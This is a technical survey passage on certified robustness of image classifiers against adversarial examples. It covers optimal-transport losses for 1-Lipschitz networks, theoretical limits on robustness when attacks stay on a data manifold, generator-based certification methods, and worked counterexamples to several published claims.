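The best-developed method that connects class-to-class transport with certificates uses the transport to train the classifier, without requiring attacks to follow it. *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2021) starts from the dual problem in Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which is to find the 1-Lipschitz function F whose mean values on the two classes differ most. A network can approximate F and classify each input by whether its score falls above or below the midpoint between the two class means.

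This turned out to be a poor classifier, even on two interlocking crescents that are easy to separate. The scores of the two classes can overlap even when their means are far apart. Suppose three quarters of class A are at 0 and the rest at 4, while all of class B is at 5. The best function is F(x) = −x, with means of −1 and −5. The midpoint is −3, which puts the boundary at x = 3. The classifier therefore mislabels the inputs of class A at 4, although a boundary at 4.5 would have made no mistakes.

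Serrurier and colleagues therefore add a penalty. With y = 1 for class A and y = −1 for class B, their hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss is

(mean of F over B) − (mean of F over A) + λ · mean of max(0, m − yF(x)).

Training minimizes this loss over 1-Lipschitz networks. The first two terms push the class means apart. The last term, called a hinge loss, penalizes every input whose score isn't at least m on the correct side of zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In the example, with m = 0.4 and equally common classes, the best functions are c − x for any c between 4.4 and 4.6, and they all classify every input correctly.

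Serrurier and colleagues state that, for equally common classes, the best function makes no errors if inputs of different classes are always more than 2m apart. In the example they are only 1 apart, so a margin of m = 1.5 is too large. The best function is then 3.5 − x, which again mislabels the inputs at 4. The published statement allows any λ ≥ 0, but the result can hold only if λ is large enough, because at λ = 0 the penalty disappears and only the difference in means remains.

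Minimizing the new loss is still the dual of a transport problem, but a modified one. When m = 1, each input may carry up to 1 + λ times its normal mass, so the transport can give extra weight to the closest pairs, which are the hardest to classify. With λ = 50, close to the setting in the experiments, this weight can be large, and inputs may be paired differently than in the ordinary transport between the classes.

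### Where the nearest attack lies

In 2021, the link between attacks and transport was an observation from experiments. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) proved the link for the function F that minimizes the loss exactly.

For any pair x and z that the optimal transport matches, with x in class A, this function satisfies F(x) − F(z) = ‖x − z‖. F is 1-Lipschitz, so if it fell more slowly on one part of the line from x to z, it could not fall faster elsewhere to catch up. It must therefore fall at the maximum rate all the way. The gradient is the direction in which a function rises fastest, so at x it has length 1 and points directly away from z. Following it backward leads to the partner:

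z = x − s∇F(x), where s = ‖x − z‖.

If F classifies both inputs correctly, the score falls from F(x) at x to zero or below at z, so it reaches zero at a distance of exactly F(x) from x. The Lipschitz margin rules out any closer point on the boundary, so the nearest adversarial example is on the transport path, at x − F(x)∇F(x). With F(x) = 4.5 − x, the input at 0 has a score of 4.5 and must move nine tenths of the way to its partner at 5. The input at 4 has a score of 0.5 and must move half the way to its partner.

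For such an ideal classifier, a path certificate holds at every level below F(x)/‖T(x) − x‖, where T is the transport associated with the loss. But restricting the attacker to the path doesn't extend the guarantee, because an attacker on the path needs to move no farther than an unrestricted one.

The certified bound |F(x)| follows from the Lipschitz margin without the transport theorem, so it covers attacks in every direction and holds for any 1-Lipschitz network, however badly trained. The theorem shows that the bound is exact for the ideal function, and it gives the direction of the nearest attack.

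This result assumes that the network has learned the best function, which training only approximates, and that the classes are far enough apart. In 2022, Serrurier and colleagues gave the separation condition as m < 2ε, where ε is the smallest distance between the classes, but their earlier result requires ε > 2m. The earlier condition is the right one, because in the example with m = 1.5 and ε = 1, the best function still makes errors even though the newer condition is met.

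F must also have a gradient at x. If the transport splits the mass of x between partners in two directions, F has to fall at the maximum rate in both, so it can't have a gradient there. For finite data sets, the 2022 paper counts the point that receives the most mass from x as its partner.

The certificate requires only that the network is 1-Lipschitz, but this needs checking. In 2021, Serrurier and colleagues scaled their convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, by a factor that they say is not a strict upper bound. The factor worked well in their tests, but |F(x)| is a proven radius only if the bound is strict.

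With more than two classes, the method trains one function per class to separate it from all the others. Each function is 1-Lipschitz, so an attacker might lower the highest score and raise the second highest, each by the full distance the input moves. The certified radius is therefore half the difference between these two scores.

### Experiments on images

In one of the 2021 experiments, networks had to detect eyeglasses in celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. The network trained with the new loss classified 96.1% of unaltered images correctly, and between 87.4% and 88.8% under three different attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2. A network trained on attacked images classified 98.0% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy under attack ranged from 32.1% to 90.5%, depending on the attack. Serrurier and colleagues took the close agreement between attacks on their own network as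 a sign that the best attack always follows the gradient. At a budget of 5, however, the three results ranged from 56.4% to 69.8%, so the simplest attacks were missing some alterations that would have fooled the network.

The changes that flipped the label were easy to interpret. In portraits without glasses, the attack added marks around the eyes and at the top of the nose. In portraits with glasses, it tended to erase the glasses. Attacks on the other networks produced fainter or less meaningful noise.

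In the 2022 paper, Serrurier and colleagues followed the gradient past the boundary. On MNIST this turned a 0 into a 5, and on CelebA it changed features such as the mouth or hair color. They also checked the theorem in two dimensions, using one snowflake shape inside another. For sampled points, the predicted nearest attack fell on the boundary the network learned.

A revision from 2023 or later adds results on ImageNet. A 1-Lipschitz version of the standard network ResNet-50 classified 67% of images correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary version. Doubling the 1-Lipschitz version's parameters raised its accuracy to 70%. The altered images were less convincing than those from the smaller data sets. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of defining a transport for every pair of a thousand classes. The theorem covers two classes, whereas the ImageNet network used a modified loss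 that gives more weight to the wrong classes that score highest.

The revision also compares the networks' gradients with ClickMe, a data set that records which parts of an image people find important for recognizing an object. The gradients of the 1-Lipschitz networks matched people's choices better than the gradients of more than a hundred other networks. The gradient therefore seems to pick out the object, but this comparison doesn't test whether following the gradient leads to a transport partner.

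### Attacks as explanations

Serrurier and colleagues argue that attacks on these networks are counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ to change the decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". An attack on an ordinary network is a bad explanation because the change is usually meaningless noise. If the nearest attack instead moves the input toward a real member of the other class, the change shows which differences the classifier uses to separate the two classes.

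Their argument relies on earlier work that proposes transport partners as counterfactuals and shows that they sometimes coincide with those from a causal model. The transport minimizes the average distance over all pairs, so an input's partner is not necessarily the most similar input of the other class. A face's partner, for example, may be much farther away than another suitable face. The network's score gives the distance to the boundary but not to the partner, so the user has to choose how far to go past the boundary.

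An attack that really turns an input into a member of another class is not an adversarial example, and the classifier is right to change its answer. If every nearest attack did this, a small certified radius would only mean that the input is close to the other class. The evidence so far that attacks do this is mostly sample images, and the theorem doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place. In the example with inputs at 0, 4 and 5, any boundary between 4.4 and 4.6 minimizes the loss, regardless of where the true label changes.

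### From images to features

A transport map can also connect things other than two classes. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), it sends clean inputs to their attacked versions. In OTAD, a defense from Gai and colleagues, it sends images to features, the numbers a network's last layer uses to predict the class. OTAD doesn't restrict the attacker, but it gives one way to extend a map to new inputs.

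The method begins with a residual network, in which each block adds a displacement to its input. Training penalizes the squared length of these displacements, which favors short, even steps. Moving a point by 2 in two steps of 1 gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single step of 2 gives 4. Following the optimal transport gives the smallest total penalty of all the ways to carry the data to the same final distribution of features. If training succeeds, the network therefore maps each training image approximately to the features that the optimal transport assigns to it.

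OTAD then classifies a new image without using the network's own prediction. It finds the nearest training images, usually five or ten, and looks up their features. It searches for a convex function whose gradient equals the known feature at each of these images and changes no faster than a limit L. The gradient at the new image becomes its feature, which the last layer turns into a label. If no such function exists, OTAD loosens the limit or replaces some of the neighbors.

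On CIFAR-10, the most accurate version classified 91.2% of unaltered images correctly and 86.1% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Solving the interpolation problem took about two seconds per image. A second network trained to imitate the solver took five milliseconds, but its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 76.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

These results come from attacks, some of which were weak. OTAD solves an optimization problem for each prediction, which makes its gradient hard to compute, so one of the main tests used the original network's gradient for that step. On MNIST with a budget of 3, OTAD kept 94.7% accuracy in this test but 41.6% under Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. The first figure therefore greatly overstates OTAD's robustness.

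The limit L doesn't directly provide a certified radius either, because it applies to one interpolation problem with a fixed set of neighbors. A slightly altered image may have different neighbors and therefore a different problem. The most accurate CIFAR-10 version uses a small network to find neighbors. When Gai and colleagues attacked that network, still with a budget of 0.5, accuracy dropped to 9.5%. Another version with a more robust neighbor search kept 49.6% accuracy, but it classified only 60.6% of unaltered images correctly.

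## What is guaranteed if attacks stay within the data distribution?

A transport path limits the attacker to one line toward each of the other classes. A looser restriction allows any input that could plausibly have come from the data distribution. Researchers usually assume that such inputs lie on or near a data manifold, a region with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Nobody has a formula for this region when the inputs are photographs, so most of this work uses a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs.

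### Two distances to another label

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares an attacker who must stay on the manifold with one who can leave it. The paper uses a generator g that maps a latent vector z to an image g(z), where z consists of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It initially assumes that the natural images are exactly those that g produces.

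For a classifier f and a generator g, the in-distribution robustness of an image x is the smallest distance ‖g(z′) − x‖ over all latent vectors z′ with f(g(z′)) ≠ f(x). The unconstrained robustness is the smallest distance ‖x′ − x‖ over all inputs x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). Every generated image is also an input, so the unconstrained robustness can never exceed the in-distribution robustness.

In-distribution robustness and unconstrained robustness can differ greatly. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and a classifier labels inputs "red" to the right of the vertical axis and "blue" everywhere else. The nearest blue input to the point (1, 0) is the center of the circle, at a distance of 1. The nearest blue points on the circle are the top and bottom, about 1.41 away. If the classifier is changed to also label every input at least 1.1 from the center "blue", the unconstrained robustness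 of (1, 0) drops to 0.1, but its in-distribution robustness is still 1.41, and no test on data from the circle would reveal the change.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) uses the data manifold to measure how much of the data is vulnerable at a given attack budget, but allows attacks to pass through the surrounding space. The theory describes how the vulnerable regions grow but gives no procedure for certifying a classifier.

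### A limit for every classifier

One might expect a good classifier to be very robust against an attacker who has to stay on the manifold. The main theorem of Fawzi and colleagues limits this hope. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, so that two images are never more than L times as far apart as their latent vectors. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images with an in-distribution robustness of at most η is at least

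1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L, this is 1 − 1.253 × 0.135, or about 0.83. For any classifier, at least 83% of the images are within 2L of another generated image with a different label.

The number of latent dimensions d matters, even though it isn't in the formula, because a latent vector typically has a norm of about √d. If we scale the images to the same typical norm and L is 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's norm at d = 100 and only 2% at d = 10,000. The theorem therefore implies small adversarial changes when d is large and L is small compared with √d.

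The proof rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of latent vectors has probability Φ(a), where Φ is again the normal distribution function, then the set of all vectors within distance t of it has probability at least Φ(a + t). Suppose there are ten equally common labels. The latent vectors whose images are not labeled "cat" have probability 0.9, which is Φ(1.28). Adding every vector within 0.5 of them raises this to at least Φ(1.78), or about 0.963. The added vectors all produce images labeled "cat", and they account for at least 63% of the probability of that label. Since g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, each of these images is within 0.5L of an image with another label. The same holds for the other nine labels, so at least 63% of all images have an in-distribution robustness of at most 0.5L.

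With only two equally common classes, the same calculation gives 38%. More classes mean more boundaries, so a typical image is closer to one of them. The exponential formula is a simplified, weaker version of this calculation. For two equally common classes at 2L, it gives 83%, while the full calculation gives 95%.

The inequality is exact for a half-space, the set on one side of a flat boundary. The most robust classifier is therefore one whose boundaries are flat in the latent space, even if they are strongly curved in the space of images. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first latent number has a flat boundary. With d = 100, a latent vector is about 10 long, but its first number is usually between −1 and 1, so most vectors are close even to this boundary. Other shapes can be much worse, such as the checkerboard considered by Fawzi and colleagues, which divides the latent space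 into unit cells with alternating labels. At d = 100, at least 99% of latent vectors are within 0.05 of a vector with the other label, compared with 4% for the flat boundary.

An attacker may not need to know the classifier. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of the images and no label covers more than 45%, then for at least 73% of the images, some change of size 2L or less flips both predictions.

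The theorem counts every change of label, including the correct ones. It therefore applies even to a classifier that never makes a mistake, in which case the nearby images with other labels belong to other classes. So the theorem also describes the data, since a smooth generator with many latent dimensions places most images close to another class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people can be fooled only by large changes, natural images can't come from such a generator. Using a separate generator for each class avoids the problem, because the classes no longer have to touch.

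To see how close real classifiers come to the limit, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10. The bound implies that, for any classifier, changes of at most 10% of the typical image norm are enough to change the label of a quarter of the images. A standard Wide ResNet was far less robust than the bound allows. For a quarter of the images, an in-distribution attack needed a change of at most 0.59% of the norm, and an unconstrained attack needed at most 0.020%. Training the network on images altered by ordinary attacks raised the unconstrained figure tenfold, to 0.20%, but raised the in-distribution figure by only about 40%, to 0.83%.

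The measured distances are only upper bounds, and the 10% limit depends on an estimate of the generator's smoothness that holds only with high probability. The limit in the latent space does not depend on smoothness. It was about 1.6% of the typical vector length, and the Wide ResNet reached 0.3%.

In practice, generators only approximate the data distribution. For this case, another theorem in the paper gives an upper bound on the average unconstrained robustness of real images. With two equally common classes, a generator with Lipschitz constant L, and a Wasserstein distance of δ between generated and real images, the bound is about 0.80L + δ. It does not apply to in-distribution robustness, because the altered image in the proof is generated and may not lie on the true manifold.

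### Attacks on and off the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether ordinary attacks stay on the manifold. They made one data set, FONTS, so that they would know its manifold exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with each letter shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a program. The latent variables are the letter, the typeface and the settings of these transformations. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (portraits).

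To measure how far an attacked image is from the manifold, Stutz and colleagues looked for the closest point on it. On FONTS, they varied the transformation while keeping the letter and typeface fixed. On EMNIST, they used the flat surface that passes through the original image in the directions of the 50 nearest training images. On both data sets, the closest point was almost always the original image or very near it, which means the attack had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

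Stutz and colleagues attribute this to training, which brings the loss close to zero at all points of the manifold near an image, so the loss hardly changes along the manifold. The loss must then rise fastest in a direction away from the manifold, and most attacks follow that direction.

The right angle on EMNIST is weaker evidence than it seems. The images have 784 pixels and the flat surface has at most 50 dimensions, so a change in a random direction would also have about 97% of its length off the surface. The measurement therefore shows that the attacks align with the directions in which real digits vary no more than a random change would, but it doesn't show that they align less. Images from attacks on the manifold were clearly closer to the surface, so the measurement does separate the two kinds of attack.

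To produce such attacks, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class. They encoded an image as a latent vector, then changed each latent number by up to 0.3 to search for a generated image that the classifier mislabeled. The attacks made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

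Their definition is stricter than that of Fawzi and colleagues because it requires an on-manifold adversarial example to keep its true label. This is why each class has its own generator. A perfect classifier therefore has no on-manifold adversarial examples, even though its in-distribution robustness as Fawzi and colleagues define it may be small.

Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared each network's test error with the success rate of the attacks. With more training data, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except in networks trained to resist them. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, meaning accuracy on new data. An on-manifold adversarial example is an input that could have occurred naturally, so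 mislabeling it is an ordinary mistake.

The relation was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less realistic. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold examples looked unrealistic. The training method based on this idea, which trains the network with on-manifold attacks, also depended on how realistic the generated images were. It improved accuracy considerably on FONTS, less on EMNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST.

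On-manifold robustness still differs from test error, which is an average over inputs, because it depends on the worst input near each one. The isoperimetric inequality gives an upper limit on robustness for a given error rate. If a classifier errs on 1% of normally distributed latent vectors, at least half of all vectors are within a distance of 2.33 of an error. At an error rate of 0.1%, this distance rises to 3.09. A low error rate thus allows more robustness but doesn't ensure it, because the errors may be scattered in small regions throughout the latent space. A certificate can therefore prove robustness that a low test error doesn't guarantee. But it covers mistakes on natural inputs, and its threat model excludes most of the faint noise patterns that made adversarial examples famous.

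### Certificates along a latent line

A generator followed by a classifier is a larger neural network whose input is the latent vector. We can therefore certify a set of plausible images by taking a set of latent vectors and proving that the combined network gives all of them the same label. The simplest such set of latent vectors is a line segment.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) uses the example of a turning head. An encoder converts a portrait and its mirror image into two latent vectors. The generator turns the points on the line between them into portraits of the same person at intermediate angles. The task is to prove that a second network, which detects attributes such as baldness, gives the same answer at every angle.

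Verifiers that enclose a generator's images in a convex set are poorly suited to proving a property of those images, because a convex set that contains two images also contains their average. If the two images show faces looking in different directions, the average shows both faces overlaid. The verifier has to prove the property for that image too, although the generator never produces it. In tests on a smaller pair of networks for MNIST, two precise methods of this type proved nothing.

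Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm avoids this problem by splitting a line wherever a ReLU switches and following the chain of segments that the generator turns it into. But a generator bends the line much more than a classifier does, and there can be too many segments to fit in memory. ApproxLine, by Mirman and colleagues, keeps some segments exact and replaces each group of short, neighboring ones with a box, which stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit.

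In a small example with two units, the chain runs from (1, 2) through (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5) and (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), and its four segments represent 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the original line. The ReLUs cut two of the segments in half, which makes six. ApproxLine encloses the first five in a box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5), which represents 60% of the line. After the last layer, the whole box has the desired label, but part of the remaining segment does not. This proves that at least 60% of the line has the desired label. Since the last segment is still exact, the algorithm can also calculate how much of it has that label.

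ApproxLine can thus certify the whole line or give lower and upper bounds on the share of the line that gets the right label. A share of 99% may be reassuring if the angle of a head varies at random, but an attacker can choose an angle from the other 1%.

Mirman and colleagues applied this to CelebA with a generator of about 74,000 units and an attribute detector of about 25,000. For 100 pairs of portraits with matching attributes, the upper and lower bounds on the average share were less than 0.002 apart. The calculation took under 30 seconds per pair, while the exact method often ran out of memory. For one head as it turned, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same at every angle.

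In another test, they added a mustache to a face and proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", did not change anywhere along the line. "No beard" kept its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. The change in "no beard" may not be a fault, since a face with a growing mustache may at some point stop counting as beardless.

The lines can also represent changes to a single photograph. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) slightly retrains a generator so that independent directions in its latent space correspond to different changes in the image. A change of limited strength is then a line segment that starts at the image's latent vector and follows one of these directions. The method converts the images along this segment into a form that existing verifiers can process.

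### Perturbations learned from examples

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) allows combinations of many changes, whereas a line allows only one kind of change at a time. It trains a generator g(z, x) on pairs of images, such as a clean photograph and the same photograph in fog. The generator takes the original x and a latent vector z, and the threat model consists of all images g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

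This generator learns how images change instead of what images look like, so the attacker must alter the original image in a way that resembles the examples. After training the generator, Wong and Kolter choose ε large enough to include the latent vectors of all the altered images in a separate validation set.

A useful threat model should contain the real alterations, at least approximately. Wong and Kolter call this the necessary subset property. For an original image and its real altered version, a set satisfies the property with error δ if it contains an image within δ of the altered one. They prove that this error is small if their type of generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, is trained to a good score. For twelve kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, including blur, snow and fog, the average error on test images was 0.005, measured as a mean squared difference.

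The proof allows the set to contain other images. Training controls the average error, but a function with a tiny average can still have a very high, narrow peak. In an experiment with changes in lighting, attacks at the largest radius began to add dark shadows that hid objects in the scene. Wong and Kolter prefer an overly large set over one that leaves out real attacks.

Randomized smoothing can provide a certificate by adding noise to the latent vector z instead of to the pixels. The formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives a certified radius in the latent space. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, a quarter of the altered images have latent vectors shorter than 2.7, half shorter than 3.9, and three quarters shorter than 10.2.

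With noise of σ = 1.22, the classifier labeled 92.6% of the corrupted test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.1% at a radius of 2.7 and 15.3% at 3.9. Increasing the noise to σ = 3.19 raised certified accuracy at 3.9 to 39.4% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.0% to 86.7%. No setting certified any image at a radius of 10.2, although a classifier trained on attacked images was still 55.6% accurate under an attack of that size.

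The radius determines which corruptions a certificate covers. A radius of 5 includes all the examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog and snow. For lighting changes, the smoothed model had to name the material at each pixel, such as fabric or plastic. It was right for 30.7% of pixels under varying light, and its certified accuracy was 12.4% at a radius that includes half of the lighting changes.

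This proof does not directly cover a classifier in use. In ordinary smoothing, the classifier adds noise to whatever image it receives, so the proof applies to an attacked image. Here, the proof compares votes on g(z, x) for noise centered on two different values of z, with the same original x. A classifier in use receives only the altered image, not x or z. It could treat the altered image as a new original, but the proof covers this only if two perturbations in a row have the same effect as one perturbation with the sum of their latent vectors. This is true of brightness, where adding 10 and then 5 is the same as adding 15, but training does not ensure it for blur followed by fog. The proof for a latent line does not have this problem because it concerns the classifier's own output for each generated image.

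### Images the generator cannot produce

A certificate through a generator covers only images the generator can produce, and most real photographs are not among them. When Mirman and colleagues encode a portrait and generate it again, the reconstruction differs slightly from the original. The line they certify runs between two such reconstructions. We can easily check whether the classifier gives the same answer for the original photograph, but the proof doesn't cover the photographs around it.

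Even small differences can matter. If a generator reproduces a CIFAR-10 image with each of the 3,072 color values off by one step out of 255, the ℓ2 distance between the two images is about 55/255. This is more than the radius of 36/255 at which Hu and colleagues certify their networks, and an ordinary attack of the same size could flip the label.

A generator can also leave out whole groups of real inputs. An average distance, such as δ in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, may still be small when this happens. If a generator matches 99% of the data perfectly and the remaining 1% is at a distance of 10 from anything it produces, the average distance is only 0.1. The missing inputs may be rare cases that the classifier also handles poorly, since both networks had few such examples to learn from.

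Wong and Kolter tested their classifiers on Gaussian blur, spatter and excessive color saturation, three corruptions that were absent from the training pairs. The smoothed classifier with σ = 1.22 labeled 83.9% of these images correctly, compared with 92.6% for corruptions that were in the training pairs. The certificates apply to the new corruptions only where the generator can reproduce them.

The opposite error, in which the generator produces images that could not occur, makes a certificate harder to obtain. Some of the letters that Stutz and colleagues generated were too irregular to belong to the true manifold. A classifier that mislabels such a letter fails the proof, even if it labels every real letter correctly. Mirman and colleagues point out that the same calculation can test a classifier against a trusted generator or a generator against a trusted classifier. If neither is trustworthy,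 a successful proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other.

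## What happens when the attacker leaves the data distribution?

A certificate that limits the attacker to the data distribution doesn't cover inputs outside it, however close they are to the data. An attacker who ignores the limit may be able to fool the classifier with a far smaller change than the certified one. How much smaller depends on how the classifier behaves away from the data, which the data don't determine.

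### A gap of any size

Suppose each input is a point (x₁, x₂), and the data are spread evenly along the segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 0). The true label is the sign of x₁, but the classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 99x₂. Since x₂ is zero for all the data, the classifier labels every natural input correctly.

To change the label of the input (1, 0), an attacker who has to stay on the segment must move it to the origin, a distance of 1. An attacker on the transport path must move it just as far, because the input's partner in the other class is also on the segment, beyond the origin. An attacker who can move the input in any direction only has to reach the line x₁ + 99x₂ = 0, which is 1/√(1 + 99²) ≈ 0.0101 away. Nearly all of that move is in the direction in which the data don't vary.

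If we replace 99 with a larger number k, the distance along the data is still 1, but the shortest distance falls to 1/√(1 + k²). At k = 999 it is about 0.001. We can make the shortest distance as small as we like by increasing k, so no fixed fraction of the in-distribution robustness is guaranteed against an unconstrained attacker.

The difference is just as large for the data as a whole. With a budget of 0.02 and the original coefficient of 99, an attacker on the segment can change the label of 1% of the inputs, while an unconstrained attacker can change the label of 99%. Requiring the attacker to stay close to the data instead of exactly on them would not help much, because an attacker who stays within 0.011 of the segment can still flip the label of (1, 0).

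Ordinary training does not prevent this. x₂ is zero in every training input, so its coefficient never affects the loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. Penalizing large coefficients or training on altered inputs would reduce it, but both add something that is not in the data.

Trained networks have gaps of this kind too. For the Wide ResNet that Fawzi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, an in-distribution attack needed changes about thirty times as large as an unconstrained attack did. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, fooling LeNet, a small network, on a quarter of the images took changes of up to 3.3% of the typical image norm for an in-distribution attack and up to 0.39% for an unconstrained one. For the much larger ResNet-101, the figures were 3.1% and 1.4%. The two networks would therefore have looked about equally robust in a test restricted to natural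 inputs, although an unconstrained attacker could fool LeNet with changes less than a third as large as those needed for ResNet-101.

### Classifying the nearest natural input

In the segment example, we can repair the classifier by ignoring x₂. A similar repair works for any classifier f, provided we can find the point on the data manifold closest to a given input x′. The repaired classifier f̃ returns the label that f gives to that point, so f̃ and f agree on the manifold. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for every x on the manifold, the unconstrained robustness of f̃ is at least half the in-distribution robustness of f.

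The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let r be the in-distribution robustness of f at x, and suppose the attacker has found an input x′ that f̃ labels differently from x. Let p be the point of the manifold closest to x′. Then f labels p differently from x, so p is at least r away from x. The way from x to p by way of x′ is at least as long as the direct way, so

r ≤ ‖p − x‖ ≤ ‖p − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖.

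Since x is also on the manifold and p is the closest manifold point to x′, ‖p − x′‖ is at most ‖x − x′‖. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2‖x′ − x‖, so the attacker has moved the input by at least r/2.

The proof works for any norm, any number of dimensions and any shape of manifold. For the segment, the robustness of f̃ exceeds the theorem's lower bound. The nearest point on the segment to (x₁, x₂) has the same first coordinate unless x₁ is beyond the ends, so f̃ classifies by the sign of x₁, and the robustness at (1, 0) rises from 0.0101 to 1. In general, the factor of one half cannot be improved. If the data consisted only of the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each would have an in-distribution robustness of 2, but f̃ would change its label halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each.

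The theorem turns an in-distribution certificate of r for f into an ordinary certificate of r/2 for f̃. The ordinary certificate covers changes in every direction. If the measurements for the Wide ResNet were exact, the repaired network would withstand changes of up to about 0.30% of the typical norm on three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images, about fifteen times as much as the original network.

The theorem also shows that, because of the repair, a limit on the in-distribution robustness of every classifier is within a factor of two of the limit on unconstrained robustness.

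The certificate must measure r as a straight-line distance between inputs, which certificates for a set of latent vectors usually don't do. If the manifold is shaped like a horseshoe, its tips are close together in the space of images but far apart along the curve. A proof that the label stays the same for a long way along the curve from one tip doesn't rule out a different label at the other tip. A smooth generator doesn't solve this, because smoothness prevents nearby latent vectors from producing distant images but allows distant latent vectors to produce nearly identical ones.

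### When the projection is inexact

Replacing an input with the nearest point of the manifold is called projection. This is trivial for a segment, but for photographs it means searching a generator's latent space for the image closest to the input. The search can get stuck at an image that is close but not the closest. Fawzi and colleagues don't cover this case, but the bound derived next follows from their argument.

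Suppose the search returns a point q of the manifold that is at most η farther from x′ than the closest point is. If f̃ now gives x′ a different label from x, then f labels q differently from x, so q is at least r away from x. The distance from x′ to q is at most ‖x′ − x‖ + η, because the closest point is no farther from x′ than x is. The triangle inequality then gives

r ≤ ‖q − x‖ ≤ 2‖x′ − x‖ + η,

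so the attacker must move the input by at least

(r − η)/2.

This requires η to be smaller than r, which also ensures that the search doesn't change the label of x itself. With r = 1 and η = 0.2, the repaired classifier is safe for any move shorter than 0.4. The two-point example shows that the bound can't be improved. If η = 0.2, the bound there is 0.9, and an attacker who moves (1, 0) by that distance reaches (0.1, 0), which is 0.9 from the correct point and 1.1 from the wrong one. The search may return the wrong point because it is only 0.2 farther away.

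η can be small even when the error in position is large. For an input at a height of 0.5 above the segment, a point on the segment 0.1 to the side of the nearest one is only about 0.01 farther away. The largest error on any input the attacker can reach also matters, because a search that is almost perfect on average may still fail badly on a few inputs, and an attacker can look for those.

A real photograph x may not be on the generator's manifold. If x is a distance s from the manifold, and r is its distance to the nearest generated image with a different label, the same steps give a guaranteed radius of (r − s − η)/2. In the earlier example, the generator gets every color value of a CIFAR-10 image wrong by one step, so s is about 55/255. Guaranteeing a radius of 36/255 would then require r to be at least 127/255, even with a perfect search.

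### Low probability and deliberate attacks

One argument for ignoring attacks off the manifold is that natural inputs almost never occur there. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) use this argument in a proof in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, which studies data where some classes have far fewer training images than others. They train a network on attacked images, but subtract a penalty, weighted by λ, from the attacker's score for moving an image away from the manifold of its class. They measure this distance in the network's features.

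The theorem states that robust risk, the average loss when each input undergoes the worst allowed change, exceeds the training objective by at most a term that shrinks like 1/λ. The proof splits robust risk into a part from attacks that end near the manifold and a part from attacks that end far from it. It bounds the second part by ρ times the largest possible loss, where ρ is tiny because regions far from the manifold have negligible probability.

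The segment example contradicts this step. The region off the segment has zero probability, so ρ = 0 and the second part should be zero. Yet for 98% of the inputs, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can change the label, and only by leaving the segment. These attacks end close to the segment, but multiplying every distance, including the budget, by 1,000 would put them far from it without changing anything else.

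Robust risk is an average over clean inputs, so it is a mistake to weight an altered input by its own probability. The altered input counts as much as the clean input it came from, even if it would never occur naturally. The relevant probability is the share of clean inputs that the attacker can move off the manifold to a wrong label, which can be close to 1.

The argument holds for inputs drawn from the data distribution. If only one natural input in a million is far from the manifold, mistakes on such inputs can add at most a millionth of the largest possible loss to the average loss. The argument fails when something moves inputs away from that distribution, even without an attacker. Suppose a faulty sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both coordinates of (1, 0). The noisy input is almost surely off the segment, and the classifier mislabels it about 16% of the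 time.

Another problem with the proof is that it adds the penalty to the loss, whereas training subtracts it. With the minus sign, the objective can never exceed robust risk, leaving aside a separate term for the classifier's weights. If λ is very large, the attacker gains nothing by leaving the manifold. In the segment example, the objective would then approach the 1% error of an attacker on the segment, while robust risk would still be 99%. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, limited to regions where data are dense.

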